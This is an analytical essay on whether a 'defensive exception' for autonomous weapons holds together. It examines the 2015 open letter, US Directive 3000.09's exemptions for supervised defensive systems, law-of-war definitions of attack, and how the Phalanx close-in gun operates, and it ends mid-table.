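# Is the defensive exception for autonomous weapons coherent?

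## What the defensive exception claims

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select targets and use force against them without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly guns and missile launchers that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets faster than a crew could. Newer, small armed drones that search for their own targets have led scientists, campaigners and many governments to call for limits or a ban. Since 2014, states have discussed the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus.

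Many people who want limits on autonomous weapons think a machine may decide to fire in defence but not in attack, so they would still allow anti-missile guns. This is the defensive exception, often called a carve-out. It is appealing because few people would want a rule that let sailors die by stopping their ship from shooting down a missile in time. It is less clear exactly which weapons the exception covers, and why.

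### The claim in its holders' words

The best-known statement of the exception is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which AI and robotics researchers announced and more than 34,000 people have signed. The signatories argued that if one major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would follow. They also argued that because the weapons would need no rare materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and end up with terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories therefore asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is a disputed standard; roughly, people must understand each use of force by a weapon and be able to govern it. The word "offensive" appears only in this closing request, and the signatories did not define it or explain why defence should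 be different.

The philosopher Jai Galliott objected that weapons of the kind the letter addressed already existed. He cited the Phalanx on Australian warships, a close-in weapon system (a short-range gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles). Walsh (2015), who had helped publish the letter, replied in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that this missed the point, because the Phalanx is defensive and the letter concerned only offensive systems: "We have nothing against defensive weapons." Yet to show that robots can already kill unaided, the same article cited the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry robot in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. By Walsh's account, it has an automatic mode in which it kills people up to four kilometres away unless they clearly surrender. Walsh did not say whether guarding a border makes the robot defensive.

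Five years later the institute exempted missile defence for a different reason. Jones (2020), in *FLI’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, treated missile defence as falling outside the category of autonomous weapons because it targets incoming missiles, not people. That argument does not depend on the system being defensive.

Officials who want more autonomy in weapons also use the exception as a starting point. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep on their base. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael also called automatic fire at a missile in space a low risk, since "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". The American military directive on autonomous weapons contains a version of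 the same idea.

*AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, an article in The Conversation by a researcher who declined to sign the 2015 letter, suggested that the campaigners made the exception for practical reasons rather than on principle, because NATO, Israel, Japan, South Korea and others had spent billions on systems such as Phalanx and Patriot (a ground-based launcher for use against aircraft and missiles) and would never support a ban on them. That may well be true, and a convenient rule can still be right, but it is a reason to ask what principle, if any, supports the exception.

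### Three degrees of autonomy

A weapon needs the exception only if it is autonomous enough. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A fighter pilot uses one when he picks out an enemy helicopter, fires a radar-guided missile at it and turns away. The missile follows the target the pilot chose, much as a camera keeps its focus on the face a photographer taps.

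An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches, ready to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It is like a car on adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates by itself while the driver keeps a foot near the pedal. Anti-missile guns belong in this category when their crews put them in automatic mode, in which the gun fires at whatever meets its criteria unless someone stops it. How much protection this supervision gives depends on how many seconds the operator has to intervene.

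A fully autonomous weapon operates with nobody watching, or with nobody able to intervene. A mousetrap in a cellar at night is fully autonomous because it springs on whatever steps on it, mouse or kitten. Autonomy in this sense concerns who picks the target and when, so even a very simple device with no intelligence can have it. The 2015 letter was about more sophisticated weapons, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description.

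The borders between these degrees are less firm than the definitions suggest. Heather Roff, who compiled a database of what 284 existing weapon systems could do, complained to Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, that nobody quite knows what "select" means in the Pentagon's definition. It might mean no more than "detect". This matters especially for defence, because a crew that tells its gun to fire at anything fast, low and inbound has arguably selected a group of targets in advance. One could then call the gun semi-autonomous, and it would need no exception.

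The Pentagon's 2012 definition ruled out that reading for supervised weapons, because it counted a weapon as autonomous if it could select and engage targets without further human input, even if an operator could override it. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”*, pointed out that the 2015 letter used the first half of this definition but omitted the half about supervision. Under the full definition, an anti-missile gun in automatic mode is plainly an autonomous weapon, and only the word "offensive" keeps it outside the ban.

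### Five meanings of "defensive"

That word can describe at least five things, and people slide between them without noticing.

The word "defensive" can describe a war in which a state fights back against another state that attacked it, as the United Nations Charter recognises its right to do. It can describe a mission, such as holding a town or guarding a convoy, which a unit on either side of any war may be ordered to carry out. It can describe a position, as when a gun stays beside the thing it protects and waits for others to come within range. It can refer to the kind of target, since a missile in flight or a drone diving on a barracks is already attacking, whatever weapon stops it. And it can describe a weapon's design, because some weapons can only intercept.

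An invented case shows how these differ. Country A sends a fleet to invade country B, and one of its warships shells the coast to cover the landing. B fires a missile at the warship. A launcher on the warship's deck, in automatic mode, shoots the missile down. That night B releases drones that search the beach for A's soldiers and kill them in their sleep.

| What "defensive" describes | A's launcher, shooting down the missile | B's drones, hunting soldiers on the beach |
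|---|---|---|
| The war | No: A is the invader | Yes: B is resisting an invasion |
| The mission | No: the ship is covering a landing | Yes: the drones help to repel it |
| The position | Yes: the launcher guards the ship that carries it | No: the drones go looking |
| The target | Yes: the missile is on its way | No: the soldiers are asleep |
| The design | Yes, if it fires only interceptors | No |

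The answers for the launcher and the drones are opposite on every line. The signatories of the 2015 letter seem to have wanted to allow the launcher and forbid the drones. Anyone who holds that view cannot be applying "defensive" to the war or the mission. Someone who thinks B may use whatever machines it needs because it is the victim holds a different exception, which has hardly any limit because governments at war usually describe themselves as defending something.

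Both ways of talking are common. When the AI company Anthropic called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" in February 2026, it was referring to the war. Michael's laser is defensive because of its position and target, and Walsh defends the Phalanx because of the kind of weapon it is.

Even position, target and design don't always go together. If A's sailors load missiles for striking land targets into the same launcher, it is no longer a weapon that can only intercept, but its next target may still be an incoming missile. A sentry gun that kills a farmer who has strayed over a border is defensive in position, but its target was attacking nobody. Jones's test, which is whether the target is human, matches none of the five meanings. If A's drones destroyed B's empty trucks in a car park, they would pass the test because their target is materiel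 (equipment rather than people), but hardly anyone would call them defensive.

### Four objections to autonomous weapons

The choice among these meanings depends on what the exception is for. The 2015 signatories argued mainly from the danger of an arms race. Much of the wider debate has centred on four other objections, which do not all apply to defence in the same way.

Unreliable identification is the most practical of them. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch asked the AI researcher Stuart Russell to support a new campaign against killer robots. Russell (2022) recalls its warning that such machines might accidentally target children playing with toy guns. Ganascia and his co-authors argue that if people looking at photographs cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war, nobody can train a machine to do so on the same photographs. They also note that software that recognises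 large objects such as tanks and radars still cannot judge whether civilians are standing nearby.

In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a robotics professor who had flown fighters for the US Navy concluded that any weapon whose reasoning depends on machine learning, "either offensive or defensive, will be deeply flawed". The professor showed that a deep-learning program failed to recognise a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in odd poses, such as a bus on its side, and observed that a battlefield is full of vehicles in odd poses.

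The same article contains a reply, which is that people misidentify targets too. On 14 April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the shootdown. The professor therefore wanted strict certification instead of a ban. A weapon would have to be shown to perform significantly better than people in similar circumstances, and if one ever met that standard, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

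This objection could stop applying as machines improve. Evidence about computer vision from 2019 is old, although Anthropic was still saying in February 2026 that the leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Targets might also be easier to identify in defence, because a missile flies fast and straight at the ship, while a guerrilla looks like everyone else in the street. But air defences also have to distinguish missiles from airliners and friendly jets, and there are records of how often they have failed.

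The objection about responsibility would still apply if the machines improved. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the classic case for it in 2007, arguing that armies fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths, and that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon chose to do. Ganascia and colleagues ask the legal question of whom a court should prosecute. Roff told Conn that "you can't offload your moral obligation to a non-moral agent", and in her view the commander keeps that obligation whatever the machine does.

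Defenders of autonomy answer that responsibility moves to an earlier moment. In May 1999 an American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three journalists. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, and a review failed to catch the mistake. A former Navy pilot writing in Technology and Society argues that the people who choose targets make such mistakes, and that it is quite clear who is accountable for them. The pilot would also hold manufacturers accountable by ending the rule that protects American arms makers from liability for battlefield accidents.

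That answer works well for a building on a map but badly for an anti-missile gun, because nobody approves the gun's individual targets. Someone approves an operating mode, perhaps hours earlier, and the gun then fires at whatever appears. This objection may therefore be harder to answer for defensive weapons than for offensive ones.

Some critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued before the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a human being somewhere has to decide to kill and bear the weight of that decision. Human Rights Watch had written to Russell that compassion can be "an important check on the killing of civilians", and a machine has none. Jones feared that if the world lets an algorithm decide whether someone lives or dies, it will be hard to insist on human judgement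 in courts or hospitals. Ganascia and his co-authors, who are sceptical of much of the campaign, point out that soldiers have for centuries aimed at a particular thing, whereas with an autonomous weapon someone writes a description in advance and the weapon targets whoever fits it.

One common reply is that machines might behave better than soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a machine stays calm and could obey the laws of war where frightened or angry soldiers break them. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, some who share that hope think developing such weapons might be morally required. Ganascia and his co-authors doubt that anyone can turn those laws into code. In any case, fewer deaths would not answer the objection, which is about how people are killed.

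A more direct reply is that artillery shells and landmines have long killed people whom nobody had looked at or thought about, so anyone who makes the objection must either condemn these weapons too or explain the difference. Whichever side is right, the dispute has little bearing on a gun that shoots at missiles, because a missile has no dignity to offend. The exception fits such a gun best, provided that nobody is aboard the target.

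Jones argued that autonomous weapons risk accidental escalation because they would decide faster than people can, leaving less time for anyone to step in during a crisis. Jones also argued that two opposing systems, each built to be unpredictable to the other, would make the reliability problem worse. *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a guest article in IEEE Spectrum, argued that the debate had spent too long on morals and law, and that the real threat was war itself.

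SecurityWeek reports that Michael answered with a scenario in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might not be able to identify the target by eye, and an automatic shot in space would endanger hardly anyone. Human reaction time gives his argument some support, since even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it. Speed is the best argument for automating defence, but it is also the source of the worry. An interceptor that destroys a missile over the sea kills nobody and gives the other side little reason to retaliate, but the same launcher may start a crisis if it destroys a crewed aircraft during a tense week of peace.

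### Attack and defence in the law of war

The law of war does not supply the missing principle, because its main rules do not depend on the distinction. Schmitt (2012), in *“Attack” as a Term of Art in International Law*, writes that "attack" is a term in two separate bodies of law. One governs when a state may resort to force. Under it, who started the war matters a great deal, because an "armed attack" gives the victim a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. The other governs how the parties fight once a war is under way, and it applies regardless of who started it. Schmitt explains that this second body of law exists to limit needless harm, and does so best if it binds the aggressor and the victim equally.

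*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes alongside the Geneva Conventions, counts defensive violence as attack. Article 49(1) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". War crimes judges have read this literally. In the Kordić and Čerkez judgment of 2001, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, the trial chamber held that "the issue of who first made use of force is irrelevant" to whether an attack on civilians was unlawful.

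A crew that shoots down a bomber carries out an attack in the legal sense, just as the bomber's crew does. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

Article 49(3) limits how far this part of the Protocol applies to many air-defence weapons, because it confines these rules mostly to warfare that may affect civilians on land. A ship firing at an aircraft over open water comes mainly under other rules, though Article 57(4) still requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths at sea and in the air. The United States has signed the Protocol but never ratified it.

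The drafters gave defence special treatment in two places. Article 54(5) lets a state defending its territory against invasion destroy food supplies in the part it still controls, if military necessity demands it. Article 56(5), which is closer to the present subject, protects the guns around a dam or a nuclear power station from attack, but only if the installation exists solely to defend the site, takes part in hostilities only to answer attacks on it, and has "weapons capable only of repelling hostile action". Diplomats who wanted a defensive category that would hold up in war thus set conditions on position, use and design together. In return they granted the guns only immunity from attack, and did not loosen the crews' rules for opening fire.

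States can still agree on more lenient rules for defensive weapons if they find good reasons to. Whether such reasons exist depends on how real weapons behave, which raises three questions. The first is whether the line between defensive and other weapons is clear enough that two honest inspectors would classify the same launcher the same way. The second is whether the line matches the objections to autonomous weapons, so that the weapons it permits identify targets more reliably than those it forbids, leave somebody answerable, spare people and make accidental war less likely. The third is whether the line holds in use, when the radar picture is unclear and the crew has seconds to decide, or when a commander moves a defensive weapon forward to cover an attack.

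## The American directive that exempts defensive systems

Directive 3000.09, the American military's policy on autonomous weapons, contains the most exact written form of the defensive exception. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The political scientist Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both have since explained in print what they take the policy to mean, which makes the directive a better test than an open letter of whether careful people can distinguish defensive systems from other weapons.

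### What an exempt weapon escapes

The directive does not ban any weapon. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, describes how widely people misunderstood this. Human Rights Watch read the 2012 version as a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, and some Pentagon officials thought it was a bureaucratic barrier to building them.

The policy requires some autonomous weapons to pass a review beyond the checks that every weapon goes through. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

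In paragraph 1.2.d, the Department of Defense lists four kinds of weapon that skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend places or craft with people in them
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a radio jammer does

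The two entries for supervised weapons are the American version of the defensive exception. The directive is much weaker than the ban that the signatories of the 2015 letter wanted, because the Pentagon would let its forces have a drone that hunts soldiers if the senior officials approved it twice. Human Rights Watch concedes that exempting weapons aimed at equipment may be legitimate. It objects that the directive still allows weapons aimed at people after a review, or without one if the deputy secretary of defense waives it for urgent military need.

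The Department of Defense still puts an exempt weapon through its ordinary checks. Engineers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Lawyers must review whether the weapon is consistent with the law of war. Operators need training. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area they intend, and if it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Its design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

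Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the senior review a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should meet. He thinks the weapons that guard ships and bases can skip it because existing checks are enough to make them safe. If so, the exemption sacrifices little protection, but it does remove a requirement, added in 2023, that senior officials verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, welcomed this addition because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. Testing should catch the same danger in exempt weapons, but no under secretary has to approve the results.

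Neither version defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. For a ship's gun, Horowitz finds the judgement in a commander's decision to authorise its use to protect the ship, and in an operator's decision to switch it to automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person could handle. Neither of them judges a particular target, so the requirement does not solve the problem of responsibility.

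Outsiders have little evidence of how strictly officials apply the policy. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. By January 2023 officials would no longer comment on particular weapons. Breaking Defense reasoned that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or the ones that needed it had received waivers.

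### The five conditions

A supervised weapon that defends people must meet five conditions to be exempt from the senior review. All five concern how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, and nobody checks each shot against them. The Department of Defense wants officials to record whether the weapon meets the conditions before development and again before fielding, and it forbids commanders to use the weapon in other ways without specific approval.

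An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it in time, though the definition sets no minimum number of seconds. Still, a weapon meant to run with nobody watching can hardly qualify for the exemption. Emil Michael's anti-drone laser would therefore need senior review under his own department's policy unless someone watched it while the base slept.

The exemption also applies only to weapons that attack "materiel targets", or equipment. The glossary refers to a separate military dictionary for the exact meaning. A crewed aircraft is a hard case, because a reader might assume that a rule about equipment stops machines from killing people. Scharre reads the term as covering objects such as aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles. Horowitz likewise counts aircraft among the threats that an exempt ship's gun may engage. On the drafters' own understanding, then, a crewed aircraft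 is a materiel target. The machine selects the aircraft as its target, although the attack also kills the pilot. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that tanks raise the same problem and concluded that "there's a lot of vagueness there".

This reading makes sense for a warship, which needs protection from bombers as well as missiles. But it protects far fewer people than Jones's test, which allowed missile defence because no person is the target. The condition also restricts only a weapon's purpose. The exemption allows a battery to fire at aircraft it identifies as attackers, so one that shoots down an airliner by mistake, killing everyone aboard, has still acted within it.

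To be exempt, the weapon must also serve "local defense" and intercept an attempted "time-critical or saturation" attack. The department defines none of these terms and gives no distance for "local". A saturation attack normally means one that involves more weapons at once than operators could handle one by one. A time-critical attack presumably leaves a person too little time to decide. The directive sensibly applies the argument from speed here by limiting automatic fire to the moments when human reactions would fail.

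The difficulty is the word "attempted". A crew must already have identified an aircraft correctly to know that it is attempting an attack, and not flying home or following an airline route. The condition therefore presupposes correct identification, which is the problem that critics of autonomous weapons worry about most.

Finally, the weapon must protect a place or craft with people in it. This is the easiest condition to check, and it ties the exemption to saving lives.

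Together, the conditions define a weapon as defensive by its position and its target, regardless of who started the war. In the hypothetical invasion of country B by country A, the launcher on A's warship would qualify, but B's soldier-hunting drones would not. The weapon's design doesn't matter either, unlike in the Additional Protocol I rule on the guns around a dam. An American launcher that can also strike targets on land may be exempt, provided that the navy intends its automatic mode only for defence.

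### What changed between 2012 and 2023

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's announcement of the second version, said that the directive's core was unchanged. That is a fair description of the review procedure, but the defensive exemption became wider.

Some revisions did make the policy stricter. Any weapon with an autonomous mode now counts as autonomous, even if its crew normally picks the targets. Weapons must stay within a geographic area as well as a time limit. A substantial change to an approved weapon's software, mission or targets requires a new review.

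The new version also defines a "specific target group", which the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has to select. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a general class or type of target is not. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document. The definition is a further reason to reject the idea that a crew selects targets by setting its gun's criteria, because those criteria describe only a class. Some cases remain unclear. In an example from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent after a formation of tanks that scatter before it arrives, and it is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

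The Department of Defense also changed the wording about people. The 2012 version let supervised weapons engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", and the 2023 version refers to "materiel targets" instead. Scharre thinks the substance is the same, and he is probably right, since a weapon could select an occupied aircraft under either wording. But the moral limit was explicit in the older phrase, while readers of the newer one have to infer that "materiel" excludes people but not equipment with people inside.

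A larger change is that the 2023 version adds "networked defense", in which the weapon can be away from the people it protects. The 2012 exemption covered the static defence of crewed installations and the onboard defence of crewed platforms, so the weapon was beside those people. The purpose is still to protect lives, but Scharre points out that people beside the weapon had physical control of it and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

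Breaking Defense concludes that if the network fails, a distant weapon may still fire even though its operator can neither see what is happening nor give orders. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before launching missiles, but it could kill people if the weapon malfunctions. The policy itself is less clear, because it requires a design that lets operators intervene but does not address what a defensive weapon should do when the link goes down. The 2012 version prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from starting to choose their own targets when they lost contact. The Department of Defense left that sentence out of the 2023 version.

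Of the additions, the clause on uncrewed vehicles and vessels changes the character of the exemption most. Under the 2012 version, a supervised weapon that defended an uncrewed boat needed senior approval, but since 2023 it has not. As Scharre noticed, the limits to local defence and to time-critical or saturation attacks do not apply to this clause, so the rule is looser for a weapon that protects a machine than for one that protects a crew.

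Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". He argued that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight, so long as it did not target the soldiers themselves.

The clause has two arguments in its favor. Uncrewed craft may be doing work that would otherwise put sailors at risk, and an interceptor that destroys a missile heading for an empty boat hurts nobody. But the second argument rests on the shot being harmless rather than on protecting life, so it would support an exemption only for firing at targets with nobody aboard. The clause has no such limit. If a piloted aircraft counts as materiel, the clause allows an autonomous weapon to kill the pilot to protect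 an uncrewed craft, without requiring a senior official to have reviewed the weapon.

The revision also made the review easier to waive. Under the 2012 directive, the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver jointly, and the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version lets any one of them request a waiver. It also drops the sentence that protected the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires the military services to conduct one.

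### Four weapons and the flow chart

In 2023 the Department of Defense added a flow chart to its directive with four yes-or-no questions about a proposed weapon. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary purchasing process. If all four answers are no, it goes to senior review. The table treats four weapons as new proposals, each to be used in a mode where it picks its own targets.

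| The chart's question | Ship's last-ditch gun | Long-range missile battery firing at crewed aircraft | Interceptor guarding an uncrewed boat | Drone that hunts radars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it only semi-autonomous? | No | No | No | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon against equipment that defends people from time-critical or saturation attacks? | Yes | Probably | No | No |
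| Is it a supervised weapon against equipment that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels? | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | No | No | No | No |
| **Senior review under the 2023 version?** | No | Probably not | No | Probably |
| **Senior review under the 2012 version?** | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

The Phalanx gun is the easy case, and Horowitz confirms that it needs no senior review because it is purely defensive. The policy is not unusual in accepting such weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* observed that dozens of armed forces already use autonomous missile defences and that few people object.

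The battery is a harder case. Breaking Defense treats the automatic modes of Patriot and of Aegis, the navy's air-defence system, as exempt under both versions. But the flow chart is looser than the paragraph it illustrates, because it omits the word "local". An official using the chart will exempt the battery once he accepts that an aircraft is equipment. Under paragraph 1.2.d, he must also decide whether defending an aircraft many kilometres away is local defence, and whether an attack is time-critical if the crew has several minutes to respond. Two honest inspectors could disagree on both questions. The chart also classifies the weapon once for all its intended uses, although the same battery might satisfy the conditions when missiles are diving on an airbase and fail them an hour later, when a single aircraft approaches slowly.

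The interceptor is exempt only because of the clause added in 2023. The radar-hunting drone seems at first not to be exempt, because it seeks out its targets and protects no installation. It searches for any radar of the right kind, which is a class of target, and according to Just Security, Israel's Harpy was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition as far back as the early 1990s.

But an air force might send the same drone ahead of a group of uncrewed aircraft to destroy the radars that guide missiles towards them. If an operator could call it off, the drone would meet the conditions in the third question, because it would be a supervised weapon attacking equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles. A reviewer could reply that "defending" must mean stopping an attack already under way. That limit would be reasonable, but the drafters included it in the clause on crewed platforms and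 not in this one.

These results do not match the danger to human life. The battery may destroy an aircraft full of people and probably escapes review, while the drone, which targets a radar that may have a crew beside it, probably gets one. Horowitz better explains the pattern by noting that automatic defences for ships and bases have existed for decades and that the ordinary process is already set up to deal with them. Familiarity is a decent reason to skip a review, but its strength depends on the safety record of the older weapons, and it does not apply to armed escorts for robot boats, which are new.

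Paragraph 1.1.b excludes mines from the directive, as the 2012 version did. The flow chart and the rules on testing and human judgement therefore do not apply to them, even though mines operate unsupervised and explode under whoever triggers them.

### The order to rewrite the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the policy within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The deadline passed on 3 September. The new version must fit the memorandum's general aims, which are in tension. National security agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but they must also make sure that their AI systems are reliable and controllable, so that people can monitor and correct them. The memorandum does not mention defensive weapons, and the update could as easily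 widen the exemption as narrow it.

A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona who fought in the Marine Corps, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and sent a copy to Michael. Gallego (2026) asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops. Other questions concerned enemies who might manipulate a weapon into hitting allies or civilians, perhaps so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, which made the letter public, noted that the department had revealed little about how it applies the directive.

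Gallego did not distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons, and there is good reason not to when the concern is friendly fire. An air-defence battery operates near many of its own side's aircraft, often on an ally's territory. An enemy who can make a friendly jet look like an incoming missile can get the battery to shoot it down. The senior review would be a natural place to ask about this risk, but exempt weapons do not go through it.

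Gallego had still received no reply when he spoke to the news outlet NOTUS later in June. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official gave a general reassurance that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and Horowitz had written a year earlier that the words "human in the loop" were left out of it intentionally.

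The official may have meant only that a person always authorises the use of force at some stage. Horowitz agrees with that much, but he recommends dropping the term "loop" because it suggests constant supervision, which even many ordinary guided weapons lack. Just Security explains that "in the loop" roughly corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets. Anyone who took the official's statement in that sense would conclude that there were no weapons for the defensive exemption to cover.

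Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on weapons that work. By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no new version appeared to be public, so the 2023 version remains the one to judge by.

The Pentagon has been preparing to use many more uncrewed craft. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. As the forces deploy more uncrewed vehicles and vessels, more weapons can qualify for the exemption because they defend those craft.

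Hegseth has also pressed officials to do the ordinary checks faster. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, he told the officials who approve counter-drone equipment, in a memorandum of 28 September, to treat any delay as an operational risk. Slow safety reviews were among the memorandum's targets. A spokesman for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that the aim was to remove barriers to lawful and safe operations, and a base under attack by drones does need its defences quickly. A supervised weapon that shoots down drones over a base is also a very strong candidate for the exemption, since it protects people and its intended targets carry nobody. But Horowitz argues for exempting such weapons because the ordinary checks are thorough enough without the senior review, and his argument is weaker if officials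 hurry them.

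## Close-in guns that fire by themselves

The defensive exception is most convincing for a gun that shoots at a missile seconds before it would hit a ship. Nobody is aboard the missile, and a sailor who had to approve each shot would often be too late. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defences with a supervised automatic mode. The best known of these weapons is the American Phalanx, which is also the most numerous close-in weapon system in the world, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*.

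### How the Phalanx works

A single Phalanx mounting on deck does the air-defence work that many ships divide among several radars, computers and people. The U.S. Navy's public fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) describes it as the only close-in weapon in service that can carry out every step by itself, from searching for targets to judging whether it has destroyed them.

A search radar sweeps the air around the ship for moving objects. When it finds one, the gun's computer works out the object's speed and course and uses set limits to check whether it is getting closer, is moving at a speed expected of a threat, and could hit the ship. If the object passes these tests, a separate tracking radar follows it closely enough to aim the gun.

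None of the tests shows whose object it is. The gun does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), the system in which an aircraft answers a radio query to show that it is friendly, so a friendly jet flying fast and low towards the ship can pass the same tests as a missile.

In automatic mode the gun opens fire when the target is close enough, in practice within roughly two kilometres. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, and its magazine holds 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire at that rate. The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer keeps adjusting the aim to close the gap between them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists "kill assessment and cease fire" as automatic too, so the gun stops when its radar indicates that the target is destroyed, and can then move on to another.

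The crew's main job is to choose the gun's mode beforehand. In standby, the gun will not fire. In manual mode, it finds and tracks a target but waits for an operator to fire. In automatic mode, it fires without waiting for an operator. The crew can also adjust the speed limits that define a threat.

An operator can order the gun to hold fire during an engagement. But if the operator needs half a second to see a mistake and react, the gun will already have fired about 37 rounds. Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators of such systems may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, although they can stop the system from starting another. The Phalanx therefore fits the American definition of a supervised weapon rather badly within a single burst, though it fits well across a series of engagements.

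The US Army uses a land version against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. According to *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's manufacturer RTX, newer control stations let operators identify a target by camera before the gun fires. The gun is harder to use safely at a base than on the open sea, because helicopters come and go and rounds that miss may fall on a village. The army therefore uses ammunition that destroys itself in flight.

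Vehicles have even less time. Russia's Arena system uses a radar on a tank to detect an approaching anti-tank missile, then launches a small charge that bursts in the missile's path. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 50 metres in a sixth of a second. Nobody could approve that shot in time, so the commander has to decide in advance whether to switch the system on while friendly soldiers are walking beside the tank.

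### How much time a crew has

A missile that flies just above the water stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is fairly close. The distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first see it is approximately

$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_r}+\sqrt{h_m}\right)$$

where $h_r$ is the height of the radar and $h_m$ the height of the missile, both in metres. A radar 20 metres up can see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. The table gives the time left before impact for a missile slightly slower than sound and for one nearly three times as fast.

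| Distance from the ship | At 300 m/s | At 900 m/s | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
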